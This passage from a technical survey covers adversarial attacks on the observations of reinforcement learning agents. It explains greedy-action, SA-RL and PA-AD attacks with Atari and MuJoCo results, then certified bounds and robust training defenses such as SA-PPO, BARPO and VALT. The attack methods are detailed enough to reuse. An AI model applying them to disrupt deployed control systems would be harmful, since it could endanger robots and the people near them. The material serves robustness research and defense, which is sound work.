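Sun, Zheng and colleagues divide non-planning attacks into four types and prove that each can fall short of the optimal adversary. Their result is strongest for the greedy-action attack, because in some environments no solution to its objective is an optimal adversary. For the other three types, they prove only that some solutions can be suboptimal.

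The proof for the greedy-action attack uses an agent that makes at most two decisions. In a numerical version, the agent can stop in the first state for a reward of 7 or continue to a second state. There, the right action gives a reward of 10, the wrong one gives 0, and the episode ends. The policy continues with probability 0.7 and then picks the right action with probability 0.8. Without discounting, continuing is worth $0.8 \times 10 = 8$, so it is better than stopping, and the policy's expected return is $0.7 \times 8 + 0.3 \times 7 = 7.7$.

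Suppose the attacker can move each probability up or down by 0.2. In the second state, it lowers the probability of the right action to 0.6, so that state is now worth 6, less than the 7 for stopping. The attacker should therefore make the agent more likely to continue, although continuing is the greedy action. Raising its probability to 0.9 leaves a return of $0.9 \times 6 + 0.1 \times 7 = 6.1$. The greedy-action attack lowers it to 0.5, which leaves a higher return of 6.5.

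A better search cannot fix this, because the greedy-action attack already finds the exact minimum of its objective. The same problem occurs whenever later attacks make the agent's preferred path worse than the alternative.

The table shows what each type of attack does in this example. The Q-values come from clean episodes.

| Attack | Aim at each step | Return left |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy-action | Make the best action least likely | 6.5 |
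| Worst-action | Make the action with the lowest Q-value most likely | 6.5 |
| Expected value | Minimise the expected Q-value | 6.5 |
| Maximum difference | Move the action distribution as far as possible | 6.1 to 9.7 |
| Optimal adversary | Minimise the return | 6.1 |

With only two actions, the first three attacks choose the same perturbations. The maximum-difference attack, which measures total variation here, scores a 0.2 rise in an action's probability the same as a 0.2 fall. It may therefore match the optimal adversary by luck or raise the return above its clean value of 7.7.

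Russo and Proutiere compared three of these attacks on a six-by-six grid, where the agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches one of two opposite corners. The attacker could shift the observed position by one cell. The agent never reached either corner from 10 of the 34 possible starting cells under the greedy-action attack, 26 under the worst-action attack, and 27 under the optimal attack. Most of the improvement over the greedy-action attack here therefore came from knowing the values of the actions, and planning added only one cell.

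### Learning the attack by trial and error

When the state is an image or a long list of joint angles, an attacker can't solve the equation for $\tilde{V}$ exactly, but it can train a second agent, the adversary, by reinforcement learning. Russo and Proutiere did this with DDPG, which suits the task because its network outputs a continuous vector that can serve as the perturbation. A final layer shrinks any perturbation that is too large.

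In MountainCar, a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill and loses 1 point per step, up to 200. The agent averaged −103 without an attack, −135 under a gradient attack that does not plan, and −163 under the learned attack. When the adversary sometimes explored in directions that made the agent's least probable action more likely, the score fell to −174. Gradient attacks can therefore help an adversary learn, even though they don't plan far enough ahead on their own.

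For Pong, Russo and Proutiere reduced the image to four numbers: the ball's two coordinates and the heights of the two paddles. The adversary could change one of them by one pixel at each step. After 500 episodes of training, it lowered the agent's score from the maximum to close to the minimum. Reducing the image this way works only if someone knows which of its features matter.

Zhang and colleagues proposed a more general version in 2021, which later papers call SA-RL:

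1. The adversary's network reads the true state and outputs a perturbation.
2. The attacker clips the perturbation to the ball and adds it to the state.
3. The agent acts on the attacked observation.
4. The adversary receives the negative of the agent's reward.
5. After a batch of steps, PPO updates the adversary's network.

SA-RL can treat the agent's network as a black box because it needs no gradients from it. Against undefended PPO agents on four MuJoCo tasks, it did more damage than the five other attacks in the comparison. On HalfCheetah, for example, SA-RL cut the return from 7117 to −660, while Robust Sarsa cut it to 489. The negative return means the robot ran backwards, whereas under Robust Sarsa it mostly stopped moving.

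Zhang and colleagues put "optimal" in quotation marks when they describe the learned attack, because training may not find the best adversary. It failed to do so in one of their own experiments, where both the undefended Walker2d agent and the adversary used an LSTM, a network that remembers earlier observations. The agent's return was 1523 under SA-RL but only 1259 under Robust Sarsa, whereas an optimal adversary would have done at least as much damage as Robust Sarsa.

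### How PA-AD divides the work

SA-RL becomes hard to train when the observation is large. To attack an Atari agent that reads four frames, the adversary has to output 28,224 numbers at every step. Most of this detail doesn't matter, because a perturbation affects the episode only by changing the agent's action probabilities, and an Atari game has at most 18 actions.

The attack that Sun, Zheng and colleagues propose, PA-AD (policy adversarial actor director), uses this fact to split the problem in two. A network called the director learns which way to shift the action probabilities. An optimiser, which they call the actor, then finds a perturbation that shifts them as far as possible that way. At each step:

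1. The director reads the true state $s$ and outputs a direction $d$, with one number per action. The numbers add up to zero, because probability gained by one action has to come from others.
2. The optimiser searches the ball for the perturbation that solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \|\pi(\cdot|s+\delta) - \pi(\cdot|s)\| \quad \text{subject to the shift pointing along } d.$$

3. The agent acts on the attacked observation.
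4. The director receives the negative of the agent's reward and learns from it with any standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

In the car example, the director might output $(-1, +1, 0)$, which means moving probability from steering left to driving straight. The optimiser might then find a perturbation that changes the probabilities from (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) to (0.40, 0.50, 0.10). The greedy-action attack always tries to lower the probability of the greedy action, here steering left, but the director can learn to raise it in states where doing so leads to a larger loss later.

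### The outermost boundary

The optimiser always pushes as far as it can, so the director never has to learn how far to push. A theorem justifies this. Consider all the policies that an attacker can produce by perturbing observations within the budget. Such a policy $\pi'$ lies on the outermost boundary if the attacker can't push it any further from the clean policy $\pi$ in the same direction. Formally, there must be no state $s$ and no $\theta > 0$ for which the attacker could also produce

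$$\pi'(\cdot|s) + \theta\,\big[\pi'(\cdot|s) - \pi(\cdot|s)\big].$$

Sun, Zheng and colleagues prove that the outermost boundary always contains an optimal adversary's policy. The proof depends on what happens when the attacker changes the action probabilities in a single state $s$. Let $q(a)$ be these probabilities. Let $A_a$ be the expected discounted reward from taking action $a$ until the agent is next in $s$, and let $B_a$ be the expected discount factor for that return to $s$. Then

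$$V(s) = \frac{\sum_a q(a)\,A_a}{1 - \sum_a q(a)\,B_a}.$$

If $q$ moves along a straight line, the numerator and denominator both change linearly, so their ratio either rises throughout, falls throughout or stays constant. The values of other states move in the same direction as $V(s)$ or stay the same.

Suppose an optimal adversary's policy is not on the boundary, so that in some state the attacker could push further in the same direction. Moving from the clean probabilities to the current ones can't have raised the return, because the adversary is optimal. Pushing further therefore can't raise it either, and it can't lower it, because then the current policy wouldn't be optimal. So the attacker can push to the boundary without changing the return.

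The attacker should go as far as possible in the right direction, and finding that direction requires planning. The theorem does not imply that the largest possible shift is the most damaging one. The weakness of the greedy-action attack is its choice of direction. If it lowers the probability of $a^*$ at all, its solution also lies on the boundary, since pushing further would lower the probability even more.

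Sun, Zheng and colleagues illustrate this in an environment with two states and three actions, which is small enough to plot. They let each attack move the action probabilities in one state by a distance of up to 0.2. The greedy-action, worst-action, MAD and PA-AD attacks reached four different points on the boundary, and only PA-AD reached the one with the lowest return.

A second theorem shows that if the director solves its own decision problem optimally, the director and optimiser together form an optimal adversary. For agents that sample their actions, this holds only if the optimiser can keep the shift exactly along $d$. That constraint is hard to enforce, so in practice the optimiser maximises a sum of two terms:

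$$\|\pi(\cdot|s+\delta) - \pi(\cdot|s)\| + \lambda \cos\big(\pi(\cdot|s+\delta) - \pi(\cdot|s),\; d\big)$$

The cosine is 1 when the shift points exactly along $d$. This relaxation loses the guarantee, but the results are not sensitive to $\lambda$. With values from 0.2 to 5, the attacked agent's average score on Pong stayed between −18 and −20.

For an agent that always takes its most probable action, the director only selects a target action. The optimiser then maximises the gap between the target's probability and that of the most probable other action, so no relaxation is needed. With continuous actions, the optimiser brings the mean action as close as possible to the target.

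### Results for PA-AD

The table shows average scores over 1,000 episodes for some of the Atari agents that Sun, Zheng and colleagues attacked. The DQN agents took their top action, and the A2C agents sampled their actions. The attack budgets ranged from 0.0002 to 0.005 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

| Agent | No attack | Greedy-action | MAD | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, Pong | 21 | −10 | 15 | 20 | −21 |
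| DQN, Boxing | 96 | 53 | 95 | 94 | 19 |
| DQN, RoadRunner | 46,278 | 17,012 | 36,074 | 43,615 | 0 |
| A2C, Pong | 20 | −4 | 18 | 20 | −13 |
| A2C, Breakout | 356 | 86 | 304 | 353 | 44 |
| A2C, Seaquest | 1752 | 356 | 46 | 1752 | 4 |

PA-AD produced the lowest average score in all 13 combinations of game and agent. PA-AD and the greedy-action attack both used a single FGSM step, so PA-AD's advantage can't come from a longer search. But the margin was sometimes small. On Pong with A2C, adding momentum to the greedy-action attack brought the score to −11, close to PA-AD's −13.

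The greedy-action attack worked well despite its theoretical weakness. It did more damage than MAD in 12 of the 13 cases, even though MAD took ten gradient steps. Although it is short-sighted, it also did far more damage than SA-RL, a planned attack that failed to train. SA-RL mostly did no more damage than random noise, even with as many training steps as PA-AD.

SA-RL has far fewer numbers to output on MuJoCo. The next table shows the average returns of undefended PPO agents over 50 episodes, with the usual MuJoCo budgets.

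| Task | No attack | MAD | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3167 | 1410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker2d | 4472 | 2869 | 1336 | 1086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 7117 | 1836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 5687 | 1759 | 268 | −872 | −2580 |

PA-AD was stronger than SA-RL on every task except HalfCheetah. Its lead was largest on Ant. One would expect the director's smaller problem to help most there, because Ant's state has 111 numbers but Ant has only eight motors.

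### A later comparison with mixed results

*On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, from December 2025, repeats the comparison with newly trained PPO agents and the same budgets:

| Task | No attack | MAD | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3081 | 1763 | 756 | 79 | 823 |
| Walker2d | 4662 | 4507 | 1062 | 719 | 336 |
| HalfCheetah | 5048 | 918 | 1049 | −213 | −69 |
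| Ant | 5381 | 1768 | 1097 | −1398 | −3107 |

The Walker2d agent, which lost only 3% of its return to MAD, lost 85% to SA-RL and 93% to PA-AD. But neither planned attack is always stronger. On Hopper, SA-RL cut the return to 79, while PA-AD cut it only to 823. PA-AD did slightly less damage than Robust Sarsa, so it can't have been near the optimum. Sun, Zheng and colleagues had found PA-AD stronger than SA-RL on Hopper. The two papers used different agents, and their adversaries may have differed in how well they were tuned for the task. On Ant, PA-AD was much stronger in both papers.

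The averages also may not show how reliable an attack is. On Hopper, the return under SA-RL had a standard deviation of only 2, so the robot must have failed at about the same point in every episode. On Walker2d, the standard deviation under SA-RL was 1079, larger than the average return of 719. The attack probably ended most episodes early but let the robot walk for a long time in a few.

### Training time and access to the environment

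The greedy-action attack needs no training, but a planned attack has to learn from millions of steps. Sun, Zheng and colleagues took 1.92 hours to train an SA-RL adversary for Walker2d on a GeForce RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, and 1.46 hours to train a PA-AD adversary. For Ant, they took 4.88 and 3.76 hours.

These attacks take a lot of compute mainly because one adversary is rarely enough. Zhang and colleagues trained 100 to 200 SA-RL adversaries with different settings against each agent and reported the most damaging one. Sun, Zheng and colleagues trained 50 PA-AD adversaries per agent. For Walker2d, this works out to 190 to 380 GPU-hours for SA-RL and 73 for PA-AD.

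Training fewer SA-RL adversaries risks missing an effective one. Sun, Zheng and colleagues tried 216 combinations of settings for each method on Walker2d. Only one SA-RL adversary brought the return below 2000, and most left it between 4000 and 4500, about the same as without an attack. An evaluator who tried 30 of those combinations at random would have had a 14% chance of finding the one that worked. About a fifth of the PA-AD adversaries brought the return below 2000, so an evaluator would have had a roughly 90% chance of finding at least one of them in ten random tries.

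PA-AD probably trains more reliably than SA-RL because its optimiser pushes the action probabilities as far as possible even before the director is trained, so its first attacks resemble MAD. An untrained SA-RL adversary produces little more than random noise, and if this noise never changes the agent's return, the adversary has nothing to learn from. SA-RL can train poorly even when the state is small. On MountainCar, whose state has only two numbers, it lowered the score only to −128, while PA-AD reached −199, almost the minimum of −200.

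Unlike PA-AD, SA-RL does not need white-box access, but it has to control the agent's observations and see its rewards throughout training. An adversary for Walker2d trains for 2 million steps, which would take 11 hours of continuous running on a physical robot that makes 50 decisions per second. Training 100 adversaries would take about 46 days. An outside attacker would almost certainly have to train in a simulator and hope that the attack transferred.

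Trained adversaries can be reused to some extent. Russo and Proutiere trained each adversary with a budget of 0.05, then used it at other budgets by changing only the layer that limits the perturbation. They also tested their adversaries on other agents trained for the same task. On a version of MountainCar with continuous actions, an adversary reduced its original target's return by 10.4% and the returns of three agents by 11.0% on average. On LunarLander, the corresponding reductions were 17.9% and 11.8%.

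An evaluator can detect some failed adversaries by running attacks that need less compute, with the same perturbation budget. If the greedy-action attack, MAD or Robust Sarsa lowers the return further than the planned attack does, the adversary has not found the optimum. However, an adversary that beats every such attack can still be far from the worst case. On Hopper, SA-RL beat them all in the first comparison by lowering the return to 636, but PA-AD then lowered the same agent's return to 160.

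## Bounding and reducing the fall in probability

An attack gives only an upper bound on the greedy action's minimum probability within the perturbation ball. If a search lowers the probability to 0.45, the true minimum is 0.45 or lower, and a better search might find 0.30. To rule that out, a defender needs a certificate, which is a proven lower bound on the probability for every perturbation in the ball.

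### A certificate for softmax policies

Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by $e^{z_{a^*}}$ gives

$$\pi(a^*|s+\delta) = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{j \ne a^*} e^{z_j - z_{a^*}}},$$

with all scores computed at the attacked observation. Suppose the defender can prove, for each other action $j$, that $z_j - z_{a^*}$ never exceeds some number $u_j$ anywhere in the ball. Then every perturbation in the ball satisfies

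$$\pi(a^*|s+\delta) \ge \frac{1}{1+\sum_{j \ne a^*} e^{u_j}}.$$

The limits $u_j$ are easy to find for the linear three-action policy. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, a weighted sum of the inputs can rise by at most $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. The difference $z_2 - z_1$ has weights of $-2$ and $2$, and $z_3 - z_1$ has weights of $-3$ and $-1$. The absolute weights add up to 4 in both cases, so a budget of 0.2 can raise either difference by 0.8. The first goes from $-0.4$ to $0.4$, the other from $-2.2$ to $-1.4$, and the certificate is

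$$\frac{1}{1+e^{0.4}+e^{-1.4}} \approx 0.365.$$

The true minimum is 0.376. The certificate is slightly lower because it combines the separate maxima of the two differences, which no single perturbation can reach together: $z_2 - z_1$ is largest at $\delta = (-0.2, +0.2)$ and $z_3 - z_1$ at $(-0.2, -0.2)$.

The same limits can also rule out a flip. If every $u_j$ is negative, no other action can overtake the greedy one.

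| Budget $\varepsilon$ | Certificate | True minimum | Largest $u_j$ | Flip ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.512 | 0.515 | −0.20 | Yes |
| 0.08 | 0.482 | 0.487 | −0.08 | Yes |
| 0.20 | 0.365 | 0.376 | 0.40 | No |

At a budget of 0.08, a defender can use the score differences to determine whether the action flips, but not the probability certificate, because it is below 1/2. A defender should therefore compute both.

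For a Gaussian policy with fixed standard deviations $\sigma_i$, the defender bounds the shift of the mean instead. If the mean command to motor $i$ can't move by more than $U_i$, the density at the old mean keeps at least a fraction $\exp(-\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i (U_i/\sigma_i)^2)$ of its clean value. A loose bound understates this fraction by a larger factor when the policy is precise. Suppose the true maximum shift for a single motor is 0.3, but the defender can only prove a bound of 0.4. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the guaranteed fraction is 73% and the true minimum is 84%. With $\sigma = 0.1$, they are 0.03% and 1.1%.

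### Bounds for deep networks

Most networks contain ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero. *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wendl, Koller and colleagues, 2024) notes that computing such a network's exact set of outputs over a ball of inputs is NP-hard, and in practice infeasible for large networks. Defenders instead compute a larger set that is guaranteed to contain the exact one.

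The method that takes the least computation carries a range of possible values for every unit from layer to layer. It ignores that units respond to the same inputs. Take a policy with one input $x$ and scores of $5x+1$ and $5x$. No perturbation changes the difference between the scores, so the greedy action always has probability 0.73. But with $x = 0$ and a budget of 0.2, the separate ranges are 0 to 2 and $-1$ to 1. Based on those ranges alone, the second score could exceed the first by 1, so the certificate guarantees a probability of only 0.27.

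Convex relaxation gives tighter bounds than simple ranges because it encloses each ReLU between straight lines, so the bounds remain linear functions of the input and shared terms can cancel. Zhang and colleagues estimate that simple ranges take about twice as much computation as running the network normally, and that their tighter scheme takes about three times as much as a normal run when implemented efficiently.

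Even good bounds can be very loose on a large network. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) studies robot policies that act from camera images. It divides the width of the proven set of actions by the largest change that any attack found in the same set of inputs. The median ratio was about 16 for a network trained with verification in mind, and over 500 for three comparison networks. With a ratio of 500, a defender can't tell whether the policy is fragile or the bound is loose.

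### Action certification rates

For agents with discrete actions, Zhang and colleagues report the action certification rate, the share of steps at which a proof guarantees that no perturbation in the ball changes the top action. They trained DQN agents with a penalty on the gap in value between the best alternative action and the greedy action, and solved for the worst perturbation in two ways, one of which was convex relaxation. With a perturbation budget of 1/255, the agents trained with convex relaxation had rates of 100% on Pong and Freeway, 98.4% on BankHeist and 47.5% on RoadRunner.

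Agents trained with the same penalty but using PGD had a rate of 0% on all four games, as did ordinary DQNs. Yet the PGD-trained Pong agent scored a perfect 21 under attack, while the ordinary one scored −21, so a rate of zero may only mean that the bounds are loose.

If the certification rate is 100% over an episode, an attacker can't change anything a greedy agent does in that episode, so the return is also certified, but only for the starting conditions tested. Below 100%, certifying the return quickly becomes impractical, because the evaluator has to follow every action that the bounds fail to exclude at each uncertified step. With $n$ such steps and $m$ possible actions at each, that makes $m^n$ episodes. For example, a rate of 98.4% over 1,000 steps leaves 16 uncertified steps, and two possible actions at each would require 65,536 episodes.

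RADIAL is a training method that penalises overlap between the proven ranges of different actions. Its developers point out that changing a single early action can put the agent on an entirely different path. They estimate the damage by always taking the action with the lowest value among those the bounds can't exclude. Two of their Pong agents show that the certification rate is a poor guide to the return: one with a rate of 95.0% scored 2.45 in this test, while another with a rate of 75.5% scored 21. Part of the difference is that the first agent scored only 9.9 even without an attack, which the certification rate doesn't measure either.

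They also tested Zhang and colleagues' type of agent on RoadRunner. It scored 44,300 under PGD and 0 in the worst-case test, with 60.2% of its actions certified. The true worst case could be anywhere between those scores, because the bounds may allow actions that no real perturbation produces.

Certifying that an attack cannot change the greedy action matters less for an agent that samples its actions, because the agent sometimes takes other actions anyway. The softmax certificate is more relevant, but its guarantee also weakens over many steps. If it guarantees that the greedy action has a probability of at least 0.99 at each of 100 steps, the chance that the agent takes the greedy action at every step may still be as low as 37%.

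### Training a network that is easier to verify

Since bounds depend on the network, a designer can train the network to have tight ones. Wendl and colleagues do this for DDPG agents, whose policies are deterministic. They represent the ball as a zonotope, a centre $c$ plus a matrix $G$ of directions in which the point can move:

$$\{c + G\beta : \text{every entry of } \beta \text{ is between } -1 \text{ and } 1\}.$$

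A linear layer with weights $A$ and offset $b$ turns this exactly into a zonotope with centre $Ac+b$ and directions $AG$. In the example with scores of $5x+1$ and $5x$, both scores move along the same direction, so their difference stays constant, as it should. Training then works like this:

1. Pass the whole ball around the current state through the policy network, which gives a set of possible actions.
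2. Carry out the action at the centre of that set, and store the result.
3. Pass the states and actions through the critic as sets, and train it with the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(c-y)^2 + \tfrac{\eta}{\varepsilon}\ln d$, where $y$ is the target value, $c$ is the centre of the critic's output and $d$ is its width.
4. Train the policy to raise the critic's estimate, with a similar penalty on the widths of the action set and the critic's output.

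Because of the logarithm, halving a wide set counts as much as halving a narrow one. The weight $\eta$ sets how much accuracy the designer will give up for narrower sets.

In the best case, Wendl and colleagues could verify their agents for input perturbations nine times as large as those they could verify for standard agents. Their agents also have a guaranteed minimum performance, which the certification rate can't provide. In one navigation task, for instance, they prove that the agent never hits an obstacle. These proofs use reachability analysis, which computes a set containing every state the system can reach, so they need a mathematical model of the environment as well as of the network. Such an environment model exists for many control problems but not for most video games.

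### The SA-PPO penalty

Zhang and colleagues' defense for PPO, called SA-PPO, is simpler. It adds a penalty to the PPO loss:

$$\kappa \sum_s \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|s+\delta)\big),$$

where the sum runs over the states the agent visited and $\kappa$ sets the weight. The agent still acts on true observations while it gathers experience, and perturbations appear only in the penalty. With a fixed covariance, the penalty is $\tfrac{1}{2}D^2$ at the worst perturbation, which is exactly what the greedy-action attack maximises. SA-PPO therefore trains the network to resist that attack. With discrete actions, the penalty still limits the fall in probability. If the KL divergence is at most 0.02 throughout the ball, the greedy action can't lose more than ten percentage points.

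The maximum inside the penalty is hard to find because its gradient is zero at the clean state. Zhang and colleagues use two methods. The first is the noisy gradient search described earlier, with ten steps of $\varepsilon/10$. It may stop short of the true maximum, and the network then trains against a perturbation that is too mild. The second is convex relaxation, which gives an upper bound on the maximum. Lowering this bound also limits the true maximum, and the trained network comes with certificates. Both methods increase the budget from zero to its full size over the first three quarters of training.

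A 2020 paper compared SA-PPO with the obvious alternative of attacking the agent during training in the hope that it adapts. The table shows average returns without an attack and under the strongest of five attacks.

| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 3168 → 734 | 4620 → 914 | 5271 → 884 |
| Attacks on half of the training steps | 174 → 42 | −11 → −12 | 234 → 98 |
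| Attacks on all training steps | 6 → 4 | −113 → −115 | 141 → 113 |
| SA-PPO, gradient search | 3523 → 1403 | 4912 → 2468 | 6624 → 6074 |
| SA-PPO, convex relaxation | 3704 → 1224 | 4487 → 2076 | 6401 → 4690 |

Agents trained under attack barely learned to walk, so an attacker had almost no return left to reduce. The attack used in training searched for the lowest $V(\hat{s})$. It hardly affects fully trained agents on Walker2d and Humanoid, so its strength can't explain the failure. More likely, an agent that has not yet learned to stand gets little useful experience when its observations are also wrong. The DQN agents degraded less but became no more robust. On Pong, attacks on half of the training frames lowered the score without an attack from 21 to 10, and the score under attack stayed at −21.

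SA-PPO's clean returns were about as good as ordinary PPO's, and better on Humanoid. Its returns under attack now look too high, because the five attacks did not include a planned one. The 2025 tests in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* did include one, and an SA-PPO agent's return on Walker2d fell from 4875 to 997. That was still about three times ordinary PPO's return under attack.

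### Training against the strongest adversary

A planned attack does the most damage, which is a reason to train against one. *On the Tension* did this by maximising the return under the strongest adversary. The agents became far more robust, but their clean returns fell by 32% on Hopper, 56% on Walker2d, 68% on Ant and 72% on HalfCheetah.

The paper attributes this loss to the way gradient methods search for a policy, which is by making small changes that increase the return. A worst-case adversary lowers the return of fragile policies much more than that of robust ones. If fragile policies lie between a mediocre robust policy and a good one, an agent that reaches the mediocre policy gets stuck there, because any small change would lower its return. Even in a toy environment, about a third of the starting policies got stuck at a robust solution with a low return.

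The remedy, BARPO, uses a milder adversary, which chooses the perturbation with the largest KL divergence instead of the one that does the most harm. The agent still tries to maximise its return under attack, but BARPO also mixes in the ordinary PPO objective. The table shows the clean return and the lowest return under six attacks, two of them planned.

| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
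|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 3081 → 79 | 4662 → 336 | 5048 → −213 | 5381 → −3107 |
| Strongest adversary | 2101 → 1001 | 2095 → 1270 | 1412 → 1079 | 1709 → 1648 |
| SA-PPO | 3518 → 1286 | 4875 → 997 | 4780 → 1443 | 5367 → 2355 |
| BARPO | 3684 → 1340 | 4732 → 2699 | 4837 → 3181 | 5024 → 2825 |

BARPO recovers nearly all of the clean return and keeps more of it under attack than training against the strongest adversary does. Much of the improvement comes from switching to a milder adversary. On HalfCheetah, this switch raised the clean return from 1412 to about 3600, and mixing in the ordinary objective produced the remaining gain. On Hopper, the milder adversary was enough without the ordinary objective.

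With a fixed covariance, BARPO's milder adversary is the greedy-action attack. The Walker2d results showed that this attack is a poor way to estimate the worst case, but training against it seems to work better than training against an attack that finds the worst case. SA-PPO, which penalises the same perturbation, also outperforms worst-case training on three of the four robots.

These agents are still far from safe. BARPO's Hopper agent loses 64% of its return under the strongest attack, and a search with as many attackers as Andam and colleagues used might lower all of these agents' returns further.

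### Robust training without a separate adversary

Smoothing the policy's output can't fix every weakness. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* gives the example of an agent that has to cross a valley by either a short, narrow bridge or a longer, wide one. The narrow bridge is better when the agent can see clearly, but in fog a small error about where it is could send it over the edge, so the wide bridge is safer. A KL penalty makes the agent act similarly at nearby positions, but it contains no information about falling. To learn to take the wide bridge, the agent has to experience, or at least estimate, how acting on wrong observations reduces its long-term reward.

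The usual defense is to train the agent and a learned adversary in turns. Each needs its own experience of the environment, which roughly doubles the number of steps. The adversary's data also go out of date whenever the agent changes, which rules out off-policy algorithms, which need fewer steps because they learn from old experience.

The paper's 2025 method, VALT (virtual alternative training), removes the need to train the adversary separately. Because the adversary's reward is always the negative of the agent's, its value function for a fixed policy is the agent's worst-case value function with the sign reversed. A single critic can therefore serve both. VALT draws stored experience and uses the critic to find perturbations in the ball that lead to low-value actions. It then trains the critic and the policy assuming such perturbations will occur. A penalty similar to the soft constraint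 for Gaussian noise described earlier keeps the attacker from putting all its weight on the single worst observation.

VALT builds on soft actor-critic, so it applies to stochastic policies with continuous actions. Its weak point is the critic, because if the critic wrongly rates a harmful action as safe, the agent never trains against the perturbation that causes that action.

### Whether randomness protects the agent

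An agent that samples its actions sometimes takes the right one even after a flip, so randomness might itself be a defense. Zhang and colleagues' three-state environment, introduced earlier, is small enough to work out when this is true. Action 1 keeps the agent in its current state, and action 2 moves it to the next state in the cycle 1 → 2 → 3 → 1. The agent receives a reward of 1 for moving out of state 1 and for each step it stays in state 2 or 3, and 0 otherwise. The discount factor is 0.99, and the attacker can show the agent any of the three states.

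Without an attack, the best policy earns 1 at every step by moving in state 1 and staying in the other two, for a return of $1/(1-0.99) = 100$. Under attack, as described earlier, it earns 0. An agent that flips a coin at every step still averages 0.5 per step under attack, for a return of 50.

The table shows what each policy earns from each starting state under the worst attack.

| Policy | From state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
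|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy without an attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Coin flip | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Stay with probability 0.9 | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |

Six of the eight deterministic policies use both actions, so the attacker can always make them take the wrong one, and they earn 0 from every state. The table lists the other two. Neither matches the coin flip from all three states, so randomness helps here. An agent that stays 90% of the time does better than one that flips a fair coin, because it soon leaves state 1 and then spends most of its time collecting rewards in states 2 and 3.

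But the protection comes from ignoring the observation. A policy that always stays is completely predictable, yet an attacker can't influence it either. Randomness helps an agent that ignores its observation because the agent can't match its action to the state, and mixing actions keeps it from being wrong forever. A trained PPO policy is different because its probabilities depend strongly on the input, so an attacker can shift them. In the earlier example with a disastrous third action, sampling even made the agent more vulnerable.

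### When an optimal robust policy exists

In an ordinary Markov decision process, some policy is at least as good as every other from every starting state. The three-state environment has no such policy under attack. Such a policy would have to earn 100 from states 2 and 3, as "always stay" does, so the agent could never leave them. It would also have to earn something from state 1, so the agent would sometimes have to move when it observes state 1. But the attacker could then show the agent state 1 while it is in state 2 or 3, and it would sometimes leave and lose reward.

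The designer therefore has to decide which states matter. If episodes start in state 1 with probability $q$ and otherwise in state 2 or 3, "always stay" earns $100(1-q)$ on average, which beats the coin flip only if $q$ is below 1/2.

In response, *On the Tension* proves a theorem about a narrower kind of attack, in which the attacker can only show observations that have the same best action as the true state. The best clean policy is then also the best policy under attack, from every state, because it takes the right action whichever of these observations it receives. In the three-state environment, the attacker could swap only states 2 and 3, and the best clean policy would keep its 100.

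The paper describes this condition as realistic for most practical tasks. That seems plausible for Pong with a budget of one grey level, since the picture still shows where the ball is. It is less plausible near a decision border, such as the distance at which a car has to start braking, because even a tiny neighbourhood of such a state contains observations that call for a different action. With continuous actions the condition almost never holds exactly, because the best motor command usually changes a little with every joint angle, although an error that small may do little harm. The fog example violates the condition altogether, because the agent does better there by choosing a different route.

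Where the condition holds, a policy can in principle be robust without losing any clean return. The losses of 32% to 72% would then come from the training method rather than the problem itself, and BARPO's results also suggest this.

### Reasoning about the true state

All the defenses so far change the network. An agent that knows the budget can instead keep its network and choose the action whose worst case is best across the true states that could have produced its observation.

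Suppose a car's observation is consistent with both a clear road and a pedestrian ahead. Driving on is worth 10 if the road is clear and −100 if there is a pedestrian, while braking is worth 6 and 5 in those cases. If the observation looks more like a clear road, a greedy agent drives on. The cautious agent compares the worst cases, −100 for driving on and 5 for braking, and brakes.

An agent can use memory to narrow down the possible true states. It keeps a belief, the set of states consistent with everything it has observed and done. At each step it removes the states that are too far from the new observation, chooses an action, and replaces the remaining states with all the states that action could lead to from them. If the updates are exact, the belief always contains the true state.

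Earlier agents of this kind used the worst case both in the values they learned during training and in the rule for choosing actions afterwards. In November 2026, Venkatesh and colleagues separated these two uses by training one set of Q-functions with worst-case targets and another with ordinary targets, then testing each set with both the greedy rule and the worst-case rule. The first test used a five-by-five grid with a penalty of 1 per step, a limit of 1,000 steps, and an attacker who could shift the observed position by one cell. The table shows the lowest return from each training run, across 21 learned attackers and no attack, averaged over 500 runs.

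| Training target | Greedy rule | Worst-case rule |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | −976 | −744 |
| Ordinary | −950 | −848 |

Most of the protection came from the rule used at test time. Switching to the worst-case rule helped in 89.6% of runs with worst-case targets and in 76.4% with ordinary ones. Training with worst-case targets added a smaller gain, and only when combined with the worst-case rule. On CartPole, where the agent balances a pole for up to 500 steps, an ordinary network using the greedy rule averaged 291 steps under random noise and 300 under a random search for harmful perturbations. Switching to the worst-case rule raised both to 500 without extra training, though neither is a strong attack.

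Caution can lower the return even when nobody is attacking. On the small grid, combining worst-case targets with the worst-case rule reduced the clean return from about 7 to −687. The belief usually still contained three or four cells, some of them next to a bomb, so the agent avoided the route to the goal until time ran out in about 70% of episodes. In more than half of the runs, the agent's return was lowest when there was no attack. The loss was small on a continuous version of the grid and zero on CartPole, so it probably depends on how large the budget is relative to the map. Each decision also took between 2 and 34 times as long, and the agents on both continuous tasks needed the exact equations of motion to update their beliefs.

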